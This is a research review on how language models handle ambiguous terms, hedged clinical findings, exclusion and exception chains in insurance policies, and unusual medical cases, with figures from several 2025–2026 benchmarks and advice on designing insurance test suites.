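A model can agree with the majority and still mislead a customer if it doesn't mention that many people would disagree. Models can reflect such disagreement when the answer format allows it. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "hard to say" to questions about court opinions that three people had answered. Every model chose that option more often when one of the three disagreed than when all three agreed, and more often still when all three gave different answers.

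In ordinary use, models rarely point out that a question is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When simply asked the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions.

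These figures probably overstate the gap between recognising an ambiguity and mentioning it. Most models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, and a model that labelled every question ambiguous would identify all the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 instead tended to label questions as clear, and identified only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones.

Supplying relevant passages made the models more accurate but even less likely to ask for clarification. This matters for insurance because an assistant that retrieves policy clauses always works with supplied passages. A clause about unoccupied homes looks like the answer to a question about an empty house, even if it doesn't settle what "unoccupied" means. Su and Cardie suspect that training discourages models from asking, since the people who rate answers tend to reward those that seem helpful.

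The newest model in that study was GPT-4.1. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5. They distinguish the readings a question allows from those a particular model can answer. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which could refer to Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film or Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. A model that knows only the 2016 film can give only Johansson's name.

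To find out which answers a model knew, Tang and colleagues spelled out each reading of an ambiguous question and checked whether the model reliably gave the matching answer. They also asked it to list every plausible answer to the ambiguous question. On 100 carefully checked questions, GPT-5.5's list exactly matched the answers it knew only 35% of the time. In the other cases, it left out an answer it could have given or added one that didn't belong.

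In most settings, a longer procedure was better at choosing whether to answer, ask for clarification or decline than a model told to decide for itself. In this procedure, the model lists possible answers, writes a more specific question for each, and then answers that question several times. An answer stays on the list only if the model keeps giving it. If no answers remain, the system declines; if one remains, it gives that answer; and if several remain, it asks the user to clarify. Including the same decision rule in the instructions brought little consistent improvement.

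The rule suits general knowledge better than insurance policies. Under it, a model that identifies only one meaning of "unoccupied" is right to answer without a clarifying question. The customer still needs to hear about the other meaning, so an insurance test should count every reading the policy allows, whether or not the model would identify it.

### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model reduces a term with several legitimate readings to one, bypassing the debate people would normally have about its meaning. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen its whole catalogue instead of having people review each book. The law's wording leaves room for argument about many books, but a list of titles to remove does not show which books were open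 to argument.

People often settle on one reading too, as an ombudsman does when deciding a complaint. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models differ from people because they apply their reading to a huge number of questions, because users tend to treat a polished answer as final, and because there is often no procedure for tracing or appealing the choice. A chatbot may also answer "not covered" without giving reasons for preferring one meaning, which an ombudsman's decision would include.

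Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe several possible harms when a model chooses one reading of an ambiguous term. A user may never learn that another reading exists or that the case was borderline. An early reading can also become the default if later systems reuse it. This could happen if an insurer used a model's past answers about "unoccupied" as reference answers for its next test suite. The researchers accept that a model often has to choose a reading to be useful, and they don't measure how often the harms occur.

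Different models may all settle on the same reading, but the evidence is mixed. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked five models whether responses complied with loosely worded rules. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to agree unanimously in more than half of the cases. For a rule about showing a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", they failed to do so in more than 85%. One differing answer was enough to break unanimity, so models could still be more alike than people are, as *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* found. Even so, the answer a customer gets could depend on which company's model the insurer uses.

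### Why varying answers are not always a warning

Asking a model the same question repeatedly misses stable errors, as the previous section explained. It can also mislead when a term is ambiguous, because a model whose answers vary may be right.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) uses two medical questions to show that a model whose answers vary isn't always wrong. Asked which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, a model that gives different answers is sometimes wrong, because the only correct answer is insulin. But several medications are suitable for type 2 diabetes, so a model that names a different one each time may be right every time.

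To make this precise, they describe the acceptable answers as a probability distribution p\*, and the model's answers as another distribution p. The total uncertainty then has two parts:

CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

The cross-entropy on the left-hand side is the total. H(p\*) is the entropy, or spread, of the acceptable answers, which even a perfect model can't remove. KL(p\* ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the model's error, measured by how far its answers are from the acceptable ones. A deployed system can observe neither part, only H(p), the spread of the model's own answers.

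Suppose that claims handlers all agree that the invented clause covers a burst pipe in an occupied house, but split 70 to 30 in favour of cover when the house has been empty for six weeks apart from a neighbour's weekly visits. If their views are the target, the figures for a cautious model and a confident one are:

| Claim | Model answers "covered" | Spread of its answers, H(p) | Its error, KL(p\* ‖ p) |
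|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied house | 99% of the time | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Occupied house | 70% of the time | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Weekly visitor | 99% of the time | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Weekly visitor | 70% of the time | 0.61 | 0 |

The model with more varied answers has the larger error for the occupied house but the smaller error for the house with the weekly visitor. You can't tell from the model's answers alone which situation applies, because the same 70% appears in both.

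Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. If three models each firmly recommend a different diabetes drug, they disagree completely, but their answers together may reflect the range of acceptable ones. Tomov and colleagues tested existing warning methods on questions with several right answers, such as naming one component needed for a fire, and the methods performed close to chance.

Their analysis concerns questions that remain open no matter how much the user explains. A missing fact is different, because learning when the pipe burst can resolve the claim. In both situations, testers need to consult the document and experts to determine which cases are open before they interpret variation in the model's answers.

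### Abbreviations, hedges and conflicting records

Context usually makes the meaning of a medical abbreviation such as "PE" clear, but not always. In "PE: lungs clear, abdomen soft", it means physical examination. In "CT scan to look for a clot, ?PE", it means pulmonary embolism. A note that reads only "history of PE" probably refers to an embolism too, but a clinician should confirm this from the patient's earlier records. A good test includes all three notes. The model should expand the abbreviation in the first two and flag the third for checking. A model that queried every abbreviation would handle the third note correctly but waste a clinician's time on the other two.

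Doctors record uncertainty on purpose, because "possible pneumonia" may call for another scan and "pneumonia" for immediate treatment. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested whether models keep this distinction when they rewrite a note. They labelled 9,184 findings in 1,200 clinical documents by how certain the writer was. Three models then summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it for the patient.

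When a finding still appeared in the new text, the models kept its original level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time. They turned 38% to 45% of these findings into definite statements and made only about 2% sound less certain. Explicitly telling the models to preserve uncertain statements helped, but the best result was still only 63%. Versions written for patients, who are least able to check them, did worse than summaries for clinicians.

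The percentages are approximate because software labelled the findings, and reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct. The doctor had firmly ruled out about a third of the findings, so the results don't concern hedged diagnoses alone. Still, random labelling errors are unlikely to explain the strong shift towards certainty. The strongest of the three models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the level of certainty correctly 78% of the time when asked to do only that. As with Su and Cardie's questions, the model could often identify the uncertainty but didn't preserve it while doing another task.

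*An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) studied models reading unedited hospital records. American hospitals send data on heart procedures to a national registry, and trained staff called abstractors answer hundreds of set questions from each patient's record. Two abstractors answered the questions for 25 patients. Before seeing any model's output, they also sorted the questions into six categories by how much ambiguity and clinical reasoning each involved.

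Accuracy fell from 96% on the simplest questions, about medications and whether certain events occurred, to 62% on the most complex, about the timing of events. It fell even though Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the more complex questions and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 handled the simpler ones. Although instructed to decline when unsure, the models declined only 1% of all questions and 4.9% of those about timing. Only 12% of answers about why a patient visited the cardiac catheterisation lab were right.

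The 62% figure comes from four questions. Accuracy on one of them, the patient's arrival time, was 20%, and without it the category would average about 76%. These questions were also probably not ambiguous in the way that "unoccupied" is. The two abstractors gave the same answer about 98% of the time before discussing their differences. The arrival time may differ between a triage note, an ambulance handover and a bill, but a trained reader can usually work out which one counts.

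Matheson and colleagues therefore doubt that disagreement among experts explains the errors. They did not record agreement separately for each category, however, so the hardest questions could have had much less than 98%. Two of the researchers work for Carta Healthcare, the company that conducted the study, and the other two advise it. (A later section discusses using such categories to decide which answers a person should check.)

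They also propose getting around the problem that Tomov and colleagues identified by comparing the variation in the model's answers with disagreement among experts. If experts agree but the model's answers vary, the model should spend longer reconciling the records. If experts disagree, it should learn to give the range of defensible answers instead of a single guess.

### Ambiguities planted in contracts

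Lawyers also use models to find unclear wording before anyone signs a contract. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) tests this with more than 7,500 altered versions of real contracts, made by planting flaws in them. The flaws include ambiguous wording, missing terms, inconsistent clauses, misused terminology and broken structure. Some conflict with another part of the contract, and others with the law.

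In one collection of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 92% of those in which a planted ambiguity conflicted with another clause. Only 49% of the contracts it flagged had a planted flaw, and its overall accuracy was 48%. These figures imply that about half of the test contracts were unaltered and that the model flagged roughly 95% of those. Flagging every contract would have been slightly more accurate.

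Some of the false alarms may be justified, because real contracts contain ambiguities and the test treats an unaltered contract as flawless. But a reviewer who receives an alarm for nearly every contract learns little from it. When the models had to locate and explain the flaws, other models graded their explanations at about four out of five for clarity but only 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness, so a clear explanation is weak evidence that the model has found the problem.

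The four models tested are now old. Language models also wrote and screened the flaws, and three language-technology researchers, rather than lawyers, checked a sample. The test is most useful as a warning that a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

### Scoring the response to an ambiguous case

The model should answer, ask for clarification, list the readings, or pass the case to a person (escalation), depending on whether the readings lead to different results and who can settle the matter. The table applies this to the invented clause on property left unoccupied for more than 30 days.

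| Situation | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Every reading gives the same result | A pipe bursts two weeks into a renovation. The family is camping in the house without a working kitchen. | Answer that the policy covers it, because no reading reaches 30 days |
| The customer may know a missing fact | An agent finds a leak from a burst pipe on day 31 of an absence. | Ask what shows when the pipe burst |
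| The readings give different results | A pipe bursts six weeks into the same renovation. | List both meanings of "unoccupied" and the result under each |
| Somebody has to decide a borderline claim | A pipe bursts in a house that only a neighbour has visited, once a week, for six weeks. | Escalate, with the reasons on each side |

The two renovation cases differ only in length, but one needs a direct answer and the other needs a list of possible interpretations. Including both prevents a model from scoring well by treating every mention of "unoccupied" as a problem.

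The reference answer should record the acceptable actions, the readings and the result under each reading, so that graders can score them separately. Suppose a model says that "unoccupied", in the case of the six-week renovation, could mean "with nobody living there" or "up for sale". It has found one of the two intended readings (50% recall), and one of the two readings it lists is right (50% precision). Its score for the results should depend on whether it says that the policy covers the claim under the reading it found. A model that prefers one reading can still earn full marks if it gives its reasons and mentions the alternative.

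Scores for whether a model rightly chooses to answer or ask a question should give clear and open cases equal weight. If a suite has 80 clear cases that call for an answer and 20 open cases that call for a question, a model that always answers chooses the right action 80% of the time, and one that always asks does so 20% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the two groups, is 50% for both models.

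The tester should also reproduce ordinary use by asking the customer's question and supplying the clauses that the finished system would retrieve. Asking "Is this term ambiguous?" tests whether the model recognises ambiguity, which Su and Cardie found to be a poor guide to what a model does when it has to answer. The tester should repeat the customer's question in several forms, including at least one with the options reversed. If the model lists both readings in one form but answers "not covered" without qualification in another, the case should count as a failure, because customers can't be expected to know which wording will make the model mention the ambiguity.

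## Do models apply exclusions and exceptions correctly?

Strong models now apply most short exception chains correctly when they have the full rule and a tidy list of facts. They do worse on complete claims, which can depend on more than 20 separate judgements, and even when their decision is correct, they have often misread an exclusion. Giving stronger instructions or translating the rules into code can prevent some of these errors but can also introduce new ones.

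### Following a chain to its last link

*Confidently Wrong*, the July 2026 paper with the citizenship cases described earlier, also tests models on a longer chain than the one in the invented clause. Its authors work for Aethis, which sells the rule engine that the paper recommends. For this test, they wrote a construction insurance policy modelled on the London insurance market's DE3 and DE5 clauses.

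Suppose an engineer on a £500 million hospital project designs a beam wrongly, and it sags. The beam damages a wall that has no defects itself, and the builders then have to take the wall down to reach the beam. The table shows how the policy treats the wall at each of its six levels.

| Level | Rule | Is the wall covered so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The policy never pays to put right the defective part. | Still open, because only the beam is defective |
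| Carve-back | It pays for sound property that the failure damages. | Yes |
| Re-exclusion | It does not pay for property damaged to reach the defect. | No |
| Enhanced cover | On projects worth at least £100 million, it pays for that access damage after all. | Yes |
| Design limit | Enhanced cover does not apply if the defect was in the design. | No |
| Pioneer override | On projects worth at least £500 million, the design limit does not apply. | Yes |

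The insurer pays for the wall but not for the beam. On a £499 million project it would pay for neither. A reader who stops at the design limit wrongly concludes that the wall isn't covered, while one who stops a level earlier, at enhanced cover, gets the right answer by luck. To expose the second reader's mistake, the tester needs another claim with the same design fault on a £200 million project, where the right answer is "not covered".

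The full test has 225 cases in four domains: 56 on the citizenship exam, 43 on the English-language requirement for citizenship, 68 under an invented law on spacecraft crews, and 58 under the construction policy. Each model received the rules, a list of facts and a plain instruction to decide. The researchers ran each case three times and took the majority answer. They tested eight models, though not all on every domain.

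The leading models got every immigration case right. This means little for the citizenship exam cases, because almost every applicant in them is eligible. The English-language cases were a better test because they offer several alternative routes. GPT-5-nano, a small model, got fewer than half of the English-language cases right.

### Two ways of losing an exception

The spacecraft law has a shorter chain. A crew member needs at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt from this requirement, but not on orbital missions. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. An applicant therefore passes if

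(500 hours and a licence) or (aged 60 or over and not orbital) or (1,000 hours)

is true, and any one of the three brackets is enough.

The researchers describe two failure patterns. In "exemption anchoring", the model identifies that an applicant fails the main requirement and then discounts the exemptions. In "exception chain collapse", it fails to track which exception limits which rule. For example, a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence should pass, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in every run. Either pattern could explain the rejections, because the models may have discounted the 1,000-hour exemption once they identified the missing licence, or they may have applied it as if it were only for people over 60.

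Opus 4.6 also refused a 60-year-old applicant for an orbital mission who had 999 hours and a licence. The applicant met the main requirement, so losing the age exemption should have made no difference.

In March 2026, Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right, and all seven errors were wrongful refusals. The errors were stable, as the model gave no correct answers in 70 attempts when the researchers ran each of the seven cases ten times. If every attempt had the same chance p of being right, the chance of 70 failures in a row would be (1 − p)⁷⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 4.2%, so the model's success rate on these cases was probably below 4.2%. That calculation treats the seven cases as equally hard. For any one of them, ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

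Most of these errors had disappeared by April, when Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 cases right with the same instructions and under the same model name, although Anthropic had announced no new version. (A later section considers what such unannounced changes mean for old test results.) Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 62 to 60, which could be chance. The newer Opus 4.7 got all 68 right.

The construction cases show a similar improvement. In March, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 56 of 58 right. One of its errors was to refuse a design-defect claim on a project worth exactly £500 million, although it approved the same claim at £800 million. It had evidently followed the chain of exceptions to the last level but put the limit in the wrong place. In April, the suite was enlarged to 74 cases. GPT-5.4 got them all right, and Sonnet 4.6 got two wrong. In one, Sonnet 4.6 approved access damage from a design defect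 on a £100 million project, which is the answer a reader would reach by stopping at enhanced cover.

The researchers then wrote 20 harder construction claims. Four set-ups, using three models, scored between 18 and 20. Three of the four wrongly approved the same claim, in which builders on a £200 million project damaged sound property to reach a defect, but the failure itself had not damaged that property. According to the answer key, the claim should be rejected because enhanced cover can only help a claim that has already passed the carve-back.

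*Confidently Wrong* treats this as a model failure, partly because the rule engine agreed with the key. But the same team wrote both the key and the engine's rules. A non-lawyer wrote the construction cases, and no construction-insurance professional has validated them. The fourth set-up, GPT-5.4 with a low level of extended reasoning, matched the key, so the models may well have misread the clause, but an expert should check the key before anyone relies on this case.

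The researchers also corrected two of their results. An early version of the paper put GPT-5.3's accuracy on 11 exception-chain cases at 27%, but the test software had cut off some of its answers, and the real figure was 64%. They also withdrew a finding that GPT-5.4 did badly with little reasoning, after it made no errors on a repeat of the same 11 cases. These corrections make the remaining figures more credible, but they also show that a fault in the test software can easily be mistaken for a misread exception.

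### Why accurate judgements do not add up to correct claims

Each Aethis case lists the relevant facts and requires one decision. *InsClaimBench* is closer to a claims handler's work, with 3,780 invented claims for motor, property and health insurance and 86,656 true-or-false judgements, or about 23 per claim. The claims form 375 families, each with a base claim and several variants. Each variant changes the facts behind one judgement to reverse its correct answer, and leaves unrelated facts the same. A family works like a set of minimal pairs, except that the final decision on the claim need not change.

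The benchmark breaks an exclusion into four judgements. An exclusion X blocks payment only if

X = e ∧ k ∧ v ∧ ¬z

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Here e means that the excluded condition is present, k that it has the required link to the loss, v that the exclusion is legally effective, and z that an exception restores cover.

Under the invented clause, a burst pipe in an occupied house makes all four true. Because z is true, the exclusion does not block payment. If the house had been unoccupied for 31 days, z would be false and the exclusion would apply. A model that misjudges z gets a burst-pipe claim wrong. If the damage came from a fire, however, e is false, so a model can misread the exception, z, and still reach the right decision.

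Six models judged each rule in a separate request that contained the claim file and the text of that rule. In further requests, they decided whether the insurer should pay and, if so, how much.

| Model | Single rules judged correctly | Claims with every rule correct | Correct decision on whether to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 95.48% | 36.90% | 80.05% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 94.58% | 31.96% | 79.29% |
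| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.85% | 26.43% | 76.64% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.48% | 15.03% | 74.23% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 89.31% | 14.68% | 80.19% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.13% | 26.51% | 77.46% |

Most of the drop from the first column to the second comes from small error rates compounding across many judgements. If a model is right 95.48% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 23 judgements right is 0.9548²³, or about 35%. GPT-5.6-sol's actual figure was 36.90%. To get every rule right in 90% of claims, it would need about 99.5% accuracy on each rule.

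By the same calculation, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash should have got every rule right in only about 4% of claims, but it did so in 26.51% because its errors were concentrated in fewer claims. It was less accurate than Qwen3.5-27B on single rules but got many more claims entirely right. An insurer that compares models only by their accuracy on single rules could therefore choose one that gets fewer claims entirely right.

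The third column is much higher than the second because many errors don't affect the decision. If a claim fails for two independent reasons, a model that misses one of them still refuses it. GPT-5.6-sol made the correct decision but got at least one rule wrong on 48.20% of all claims, which is about 60% of the claims it decided correctly.

In another 5.05% of claims, GPT-5.6-sol judged every rule correctly but still made the wrong decision. The request for a decision contained the claim file but neither the text of the individual rules nor the model's earlier judgements, so these errors do not show that the model failed to combine those judgements.

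Checking the payout amount as well as the decision whether to pay exposes more errors. The best model got both right in 73.15% of claims and the worst in 47.54%. In one example, a patient submits a medical bill for 24,000 yuan. The insurer deducts 2,000 for items that the policy excludes and 10,000 that other sources have already paid. Of the remaining 12,000, it pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest, which comes to 7,000. A model that overlooked the excluded items would correctly decide that the insurer should pay, but calculate the payout as 9,000.

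### Which errors matter most

GPT-5.6-sol misapplied one exclusion rule, C07, in 44% of the claims where it was relevant. The rule determines whether an expense falls under an exclusion in a property policy. If C07 applied to all 1,250 property claims, it would account for about one in seven of the model's errors across the benchmark. The failure rate was almost the same, 43.91%, in claims where the model made the right decision despite a rule error, so an insurer that checked only final decisions would miss many of these mistakes. C07 was also the most frequent error for Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B.

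*InsClaimBench* does not explain why this rule is so hard, and it gives no expert accuracy for C07 alone. The wording may be difficult, or some of the reference answers may be wrong.

The benchmark also asked for an overall judgement on each of three matters: whether the contract and claimant qualify, what happened and why, and whether coverage and exclusions allow payment. All six models did worst on what happened and why, scoring 70% to 76%. GPT-5.6-sol judged coverage and exclusions correctly in 91.67% of claims. But when it got them wrong, its final decision was also wrong 59% of the time, compared with 42% when it misjudged the event or its cause.

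The changed-fact variants show whether a model revises its answer when it should. GPT-5.6-sol got both versions right 84% of the time when a change reversed the right answer to a single rule, and 68% of the time when it reversed one of the three overall judgements. In 11% of the pairs where the model judged every changed rule correctly and got the base payment right, it still got the new payment wrong.

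Four claims experts checked about a tenth of the families without seeing the answer key. Their answers matched the key on 93.99% of single rules and 96.79% of payment decisions, and the two experts in each pair agreed with a kappa of just over 0.8. This is good support for the key, though GPT-5.6-sol matched it slightly more often than the experts did on single rules, which may be partly because it had also written the claims. When the researchers had a DeepSeek model write the claims instead, each model's accuracy on payment decisions changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. They did not repeat this comparison for single rules.

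The experts got every rule right in 92.46% of claims, far above the best model's 36.90%, but the gap may be misleading. If the experts misjudged 6% of rules while making errors in fewer than 8% of claims, they must have got well over half the rules wrong in those claims. Either a basic misunderstanding of a claim or a fault in the calculation could produce that pattern.

The claim files are also cleaner than real ones, which may have missing or conflicting evidence. The results therefore show how well models apply rules to clear facts, and real claims would probably be harder.

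### Reversed and stretched exceptions

A score on a rule does not show how a model got it wrong. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a reversed exception. A contract charges interest on unpaid fees unless the parties have an effective written agreement to hold off. In the test case, they have only an email promising to draft one, so the exception does not apply and interest is due. The model correctly identified that there was no written agreement, but concluded that no interest was due for that reason. The same mistake under the invented clause would be to pay for rain damage because no pipe had burst.

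Yu and colleagues gave 11 models 96 questions, each requiring five rules from a list of 200. They had built the rules by complicating simple statements in six ways. The models did worst on rules with exceptions, applying them correctly 34.6% of the time. The highest success rate was only 42.7%, for rules with a conflicting instruction added.

These figures don't isolate the effect of exceptions. A model that never found the rule counted as failing to apply it, and each rule had been through five rounds of changes. Models did only about one percentage point better on rules with a reversed condition or outcome than on those with exceptions. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning where they could, so the models may do better in normal use.

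Among answers that cited all five necessary rules, 65.6% still misapplied at least one. Average scores fell from 68 out of 100 on questions with two dependent steps to 40 on those with three and 31 on those with four. In one case, a model correctly concluded that a corrected disclosure removed the need to notify anyone, then ignored that conclusion when applying later rules that depended on it. Insurance policies also involve dependent steps whenever one clause determines whether another applies.

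Models can also apply an exclusion too broadly. In *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025) asked seven models about nine claims under a simplified hospital policy from the insurer Chubb. The policy excluded injuries that arose from police service. One claimant was a police officer whose son had bitten him on the ankle while the officer was off duty. The exclusion did not apply, but six of the seven models got this claim wrong in all ten attempts, apparently because they applied the exclusion to the claimant's job rather than to the cause of his injury.

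Five of those models scored seven out of nine every time, failing the same two claims. One was the police officer's claim, and the other involved an injury from a punch, which the policy did not cover because it was neither sickness nor an accident. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got the police officer's claim right in nine of ten attempts but usually failed on the punch. All these models are now old, and nine claims are too few to rank them. The police officer's claim is still a useful test case, particularly when paired with a claim from an officer injured on duty.

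### Do stronger instructions help?

Telling a model about this mistake can make it less accurate overall. In March, the Aethis researchers reran the spacecraft cases after instructing Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption independently and warning it about exception chains. Wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but wrongful approvals rose from none to 20, and the model's score dropped from 61 to 44 out of 68.

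The new instructions made the model apply exemptions that did not exist or no longer held. It approved people with 499 flight hours, people with expired medical certificates, and people over 60 on orbital missions, where the age exemption does not apply. If the researchers had rerun only the seven cases the model had failed, they would have seen an improvement. A tester who changes the instructions therefore has to rerun the cases the model already got right, including those where the correct answer is a refusal.

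Whether the change is worthwhile also depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A wrongful refusal denies a customer a payment due under the policy, and a wrongful approval costs the insurer money or, under the spacecraft law, puts an unqualified person on a crew. The original errors were at least predictable, because the same seven cases failed each time. When the researchers repeated the test with the stronger instructions, the totals stayed the same but some of the failed cases changed.

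The large effect came from one set of instructions on one model, which has since changed. GPT-5.4 made one error with the same instructions and none without them. By July 2026, the researchers had not completed a planned comparison of three other approaches: showing the model worked examples, asking it to criticise its own answer, and having it evaluate each route separately.

Their other results show that changing the instructions can also improve scores. On a public test of whether contract clauses contain a promise not to sue, GPT-5.4 scored 53.9% with the standard instructions, which include several examples, and 92.9% without the examples. An insurer can't know in advance whether a change will help or hurt, so it has to measure the effect on its own cases.

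### Translating the rules into code

Another approach is to have a model translate the rules into code once, then have an ordinary program apply them to each claim. If the code is correct, the program never reverses or omits an exception. Errors can still occur in the translation and in extracting the facts from each claim, which is usually also done by a model.

In an early attempt at translation, Kant and colleagues asked their seven models to turn the Chubb policy and the nine claims into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Six of the seven did worse than when they answered directly. DeepSeek-R1's code sometimes joined the exclusions with "and" instead of "or", so it would have refused a claim only if the patient was at least 80 years old and had been hurt in an excluded activity, such as skydiving.

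Performance improved when the researchers supplied a list of the facts that a claim could contain. Three of four models then wrote code that answered all nine claims correctly in all five attempts. However, the claims were now in code too, so the models had less reading to do than in the original test.

Longer rules remained difficult even with guidance. On two sections of a student health policy about fertility treatment, OpenAI's o1 scored 95% and 87%, while the other three models scored between 37% and 72%. One section has a condition for women aged 39 or over and another for women aged 40 or over. GPT-4o's first attempt left out the condition that starts at 39. Another model, o3-mini, applied an exception meant only for women with premature ovarian failure to every woman aged 40 or over.

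A more recent system, VERDICT, gives a better measure of translation errors. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes how VERDICT decides whether a patient can join a clinical trial. A language model splits the trial's entry criteria into single conditions and records how they combine. It then looks for each condition in the patient's record and labels it as observed, filled in by a stated policy, or unresolved. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, makes the decision. If a fact is unresolved, the solver looks for a value that would make the patient eligible, and the explanation lists that value as an assumption.

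The translation preserved 99.6% of single conditions and got 94.3% of whole criteria fully correct. By the same arithmetic as for insurance claims, a trial with ten criteria would have only about a 56% chance of a perfect translation if errors were independent. Yet translation errors changed only 10 of 363 decisions (2.8%), because many faults don't affect the patient being assessed. A hidden fault could still produce a wrong decision for the next patient. But the fault stays in the code, unlike an error in a single reply, so a reviewer can find it and correct it for every patient.

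With GPT-5-mini as its language model, VERDICT's answer differed from the reference answer for 59 of the 363 pairs of patients and trials. In 31 of these, evidence was missing, and VERDICT and the reference answer treated the unreported fact differently. In 14 others, the reference answer was based on a looser standard than strict eligibility. Translation caused another 10, so perfect translation would have left most of the disagreements in place. An insurer would face the same problem of missing evidence whenever a claim form did not say when a pipe burst.

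VERDICT still did better than systems that relied on a language model alone. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its approvals that were right with the share of eligible patients it found, was 0.83 with GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.78 for the best of those systems. A different system that also used a solver scored 0.70, so a solver is not enough by itself. The researchers attribute much of VERDICT's advantage to its explicit handling of missing facts. They built VERDICT and tested it on synthetic patient records.

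The same study suggests that a model's explanation is a poor guide to which exclusion it applied. The researchers edited records so that the reasons model-only systems had given for rejecting the patients no longer held, then asked again. Depending on the system, the decision changed in only 27% to 65% of cases. A clinician judged about 80% of a sample of the edits valid, so faulty edits explain some of the unchanged decisions. Testers can check whether an exclusion caused a refusal more reliably by changing the relevant fact and asking again, as the changed-fact variants do, than by trusting the stated reason.

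Aethis's engine got all 225 cases right, but the researchers marked every system against the engine's own coded rules. The perfect score shows that the engine runs its code consistently, but it is not evidence that the code matches the policy. The researchers also ran a fairer test on 949 public legal questions, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts and the engine applied the rule. Together they got 94.8% right, with the clearest advantages on questions that combined several conditions. On whether evidence counts as hearsay, for example, the combination got 45 of 47 right, while the three models answering alone got between 35 and 40.

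The researchers picked three of the nine question types because they suited the engine. On the other six, which they chose at random, the engine's lead over Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 was small enough to be due to chance. The engine also helped the stronger model less, raising Sonnet 4.6's score on the full set of hearsay questions by about 14 percentage points but Opus 4.7's by only three. The benefit may be smaller still with today's best models, which are stronger than either.

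An engine can't correct wrong facts in its input. If GPT-5.6-sol supplied the judgements for insurance claims, nearly two-thirds of claims would contain at least one wrong judgement, which the engine would combine with the rest. Under the invented clause, if a model overlooked the lodger in the attached garage and recorded the house as unoccupied for 40 days, the engine would refuse a burst-pipe claim.

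A tester therefore needs to check the two stages separately. Running all 12 possible combinations of facts through the coded clause would show whether the translation is right, without using a language model. To check whether the engine receives the right facts, the tester can give the model ordinary claim letters, including the one about the lodger, and compare the facts it extracts with an expert's list.

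## Do models notice when an unusual case breaks the familiar pattern?

Models often fail to notice. Researchers have run most of the tests in medicine, where a single changed fact can make a familiar diagnosis wrong. When that happened, leading models from 2025 switched to the right diagnosis less than a third of the time. They did much better when a question contained a false statement, and the best of them failed on only about 6% of attempts at real cases of rare disease. The companies behind most of these models have since released newer versions, so the failure rates may now be lower.

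Unusual cases are difficult because different diseases share symptoms. Sudden chest pain with breathlessness, for example, fits a collapsed lung, a blood clot in the lung and several other conditions. A model learns from its training text which diagnosis usually goes with such symptoms. In an unusual case, nearly every detail still fits that diagnosis, but one detail points to a different diagnosis and should outweigh the others.

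A claim for a burst pipe in a house that has been empty for a long time also looks like a covered claim, except for the absence. The policy states how a long absence affects the claim, but a patient's record doesn't state how much weight a past illness deserves, so the model has to know that already.

### One changed fact in a patient's history

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when a case breaks the familiar pattern, using 5,383 minimal pairs of patients. In each pair, one changed fact gives the second patient, the "trap" case, a different diagnosis. The name refers to the Einstellung effect, psychologists' term for persisting with a familiar solution when the problem calls for a different one.

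In one of them, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden stabbing chest pain, breathlessness, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. A relative has had a collapsed lung. In the first version, the man has had one himself, and the expected diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the trap version, he has instead had a clot in a deep vein. Such clots can travel to the lungs, so the expected diagnosis is a clot in the lung, and the relative's collapsed lung is a distraction.

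Chen and colleagues chose patients from DDXPlus, a public collection of computer-generated patients covering 49 diseases, for whom the true diagnosis and its closest rival had almost the same probability. For each patient, a language model created a trap case by replacing the fact that best separated the two diseases with one typical of the rival. The original and trap cases stayed in the test as a pair only if at least two of three models agreed that the trap case pointed to the rival.

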